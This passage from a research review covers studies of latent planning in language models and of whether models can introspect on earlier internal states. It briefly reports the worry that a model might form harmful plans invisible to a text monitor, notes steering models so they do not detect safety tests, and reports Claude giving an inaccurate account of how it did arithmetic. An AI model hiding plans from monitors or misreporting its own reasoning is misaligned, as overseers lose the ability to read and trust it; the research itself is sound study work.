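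Later studies of open models disagree about how common such planning is, partly because they define it differently. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. When they changed the internal state at the end of the first line to suggest another rhyme, the second line usually ended in the new rhyme, and the words before it changed as well. When they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, the models still filled in a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in such models.

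But in most of these models, the change worked well only at the rhyme word. That leaves open whether a model forms a plan before the second line or keeps looking back at the word it has to rhyme with. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this at the line break in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could read information about the coming rhyme. But replacing the state there with the state from a couplet that had a different rhyme had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B, where up to 63% of the lines switched to the new rhyme. The replacement had little effect in Llama-3.1-70B, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

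Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard for planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. A model's internal representation of a word must cause that word to appear later and must also shape the words leading up to it. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word after it. The 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right, and switching off its features for words like "accountant" made it less accurate. The two smallest models always chose "a". In couplets, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned the line around it.

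They worry that a model might plan something harmful without writing the plan down where a monitor could read it. Choosing "an" because "accountant" comes next is far from planning something harmful, but the results show that a plan can influence the output without appearing in the text.

### What a model can report about its earlier states

vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, call it "a common misconception" that language models have no persistent state between tokens. They don't name anyone who believes it. Comsa and Shanahan make a milder, related suggestion in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). They write that one could think of a model as a new instance "starting afresh at each turn" of a conversation, and therefore question reports that refer to earlier turns. But their concern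 is whether a single entity produced all the turns, and they accept reports within one response. The claim that models cannot have access to earlier states is thus another reported misreading.

A model answering a question about its earlier computation has some access to that computation, because its attention heads can read keys and values from every earlier position. In the three-token example, information can travel from T0 to C3 by six routes, which differ in the layers at which it moves to a later position. With 12 layers and 100 tokens, the first embedding can reach the last position by more than 400 trillion routes. janus has used such counts to argue that introspection is possible in principle. The counts don't show that the routes carry the information an accurate report would need, and none of the routes includes the top layer's earlier results.

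Models do make up some of their reports about how they reached an answer. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in school, carrying the 1.

Lindsey devised a more direct test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He added a vector for a known concept to a model's internal state and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. A report counted as introspection only if it was accurate and the model could not have inferred it from its own earlier output. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection about 20% of the time.

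In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) adapted this test. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it computed keys and values for an opening message and a fixed reply. Then they stopped the injection and asked the model whether it detected one. The text was identical with and without the injection, so any difference in the model's answers had to come from the cached keys and values. In this artificial case, the cache held information that the text lacked, and reprocessing the text would have erased it.

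With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also explained how information flows through a transformer and described Lindsey's results, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Answers to unrelated factual questions hardly changed, but answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points. The researchers then gave the model a list of nine concepts and read its choice from a late layer. Under the best of 24 prompts, it picked "programming" correctly 99.9% of the time but never "cats" or "bread".

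These results refute the claim that only the text carries over from one token to the next, but they are weaker evidence that models introspect. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9% when it was given the explanatory document that helped Qwen. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that models can report an intervention, not that they monitor their own thoughts. They also cite experiments by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel in which models could not reliably distinguish a change to their internal state from a matching change to the text, which suggests that the models have a general sense that something is unusual.

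In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the same three researchers question another kind of evidence, the finding that models trained to describe internal states describe their own better than those of other models. They attribute this advantage to the architecture, because a model already works with its own representations but would have to translate another model's.

Tests of self-knowledge that don't use injections have also had mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes one in which a model predicted its own behavior better than a second model did after training on records of that behavior. In another, models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

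The question matters in practice because some researchers have proposed steering a model's internal state during safety tests so that it doesn't recognize that it is being tested. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues warn that researchers using such methods shouldn't assume the model won't notice the steering.
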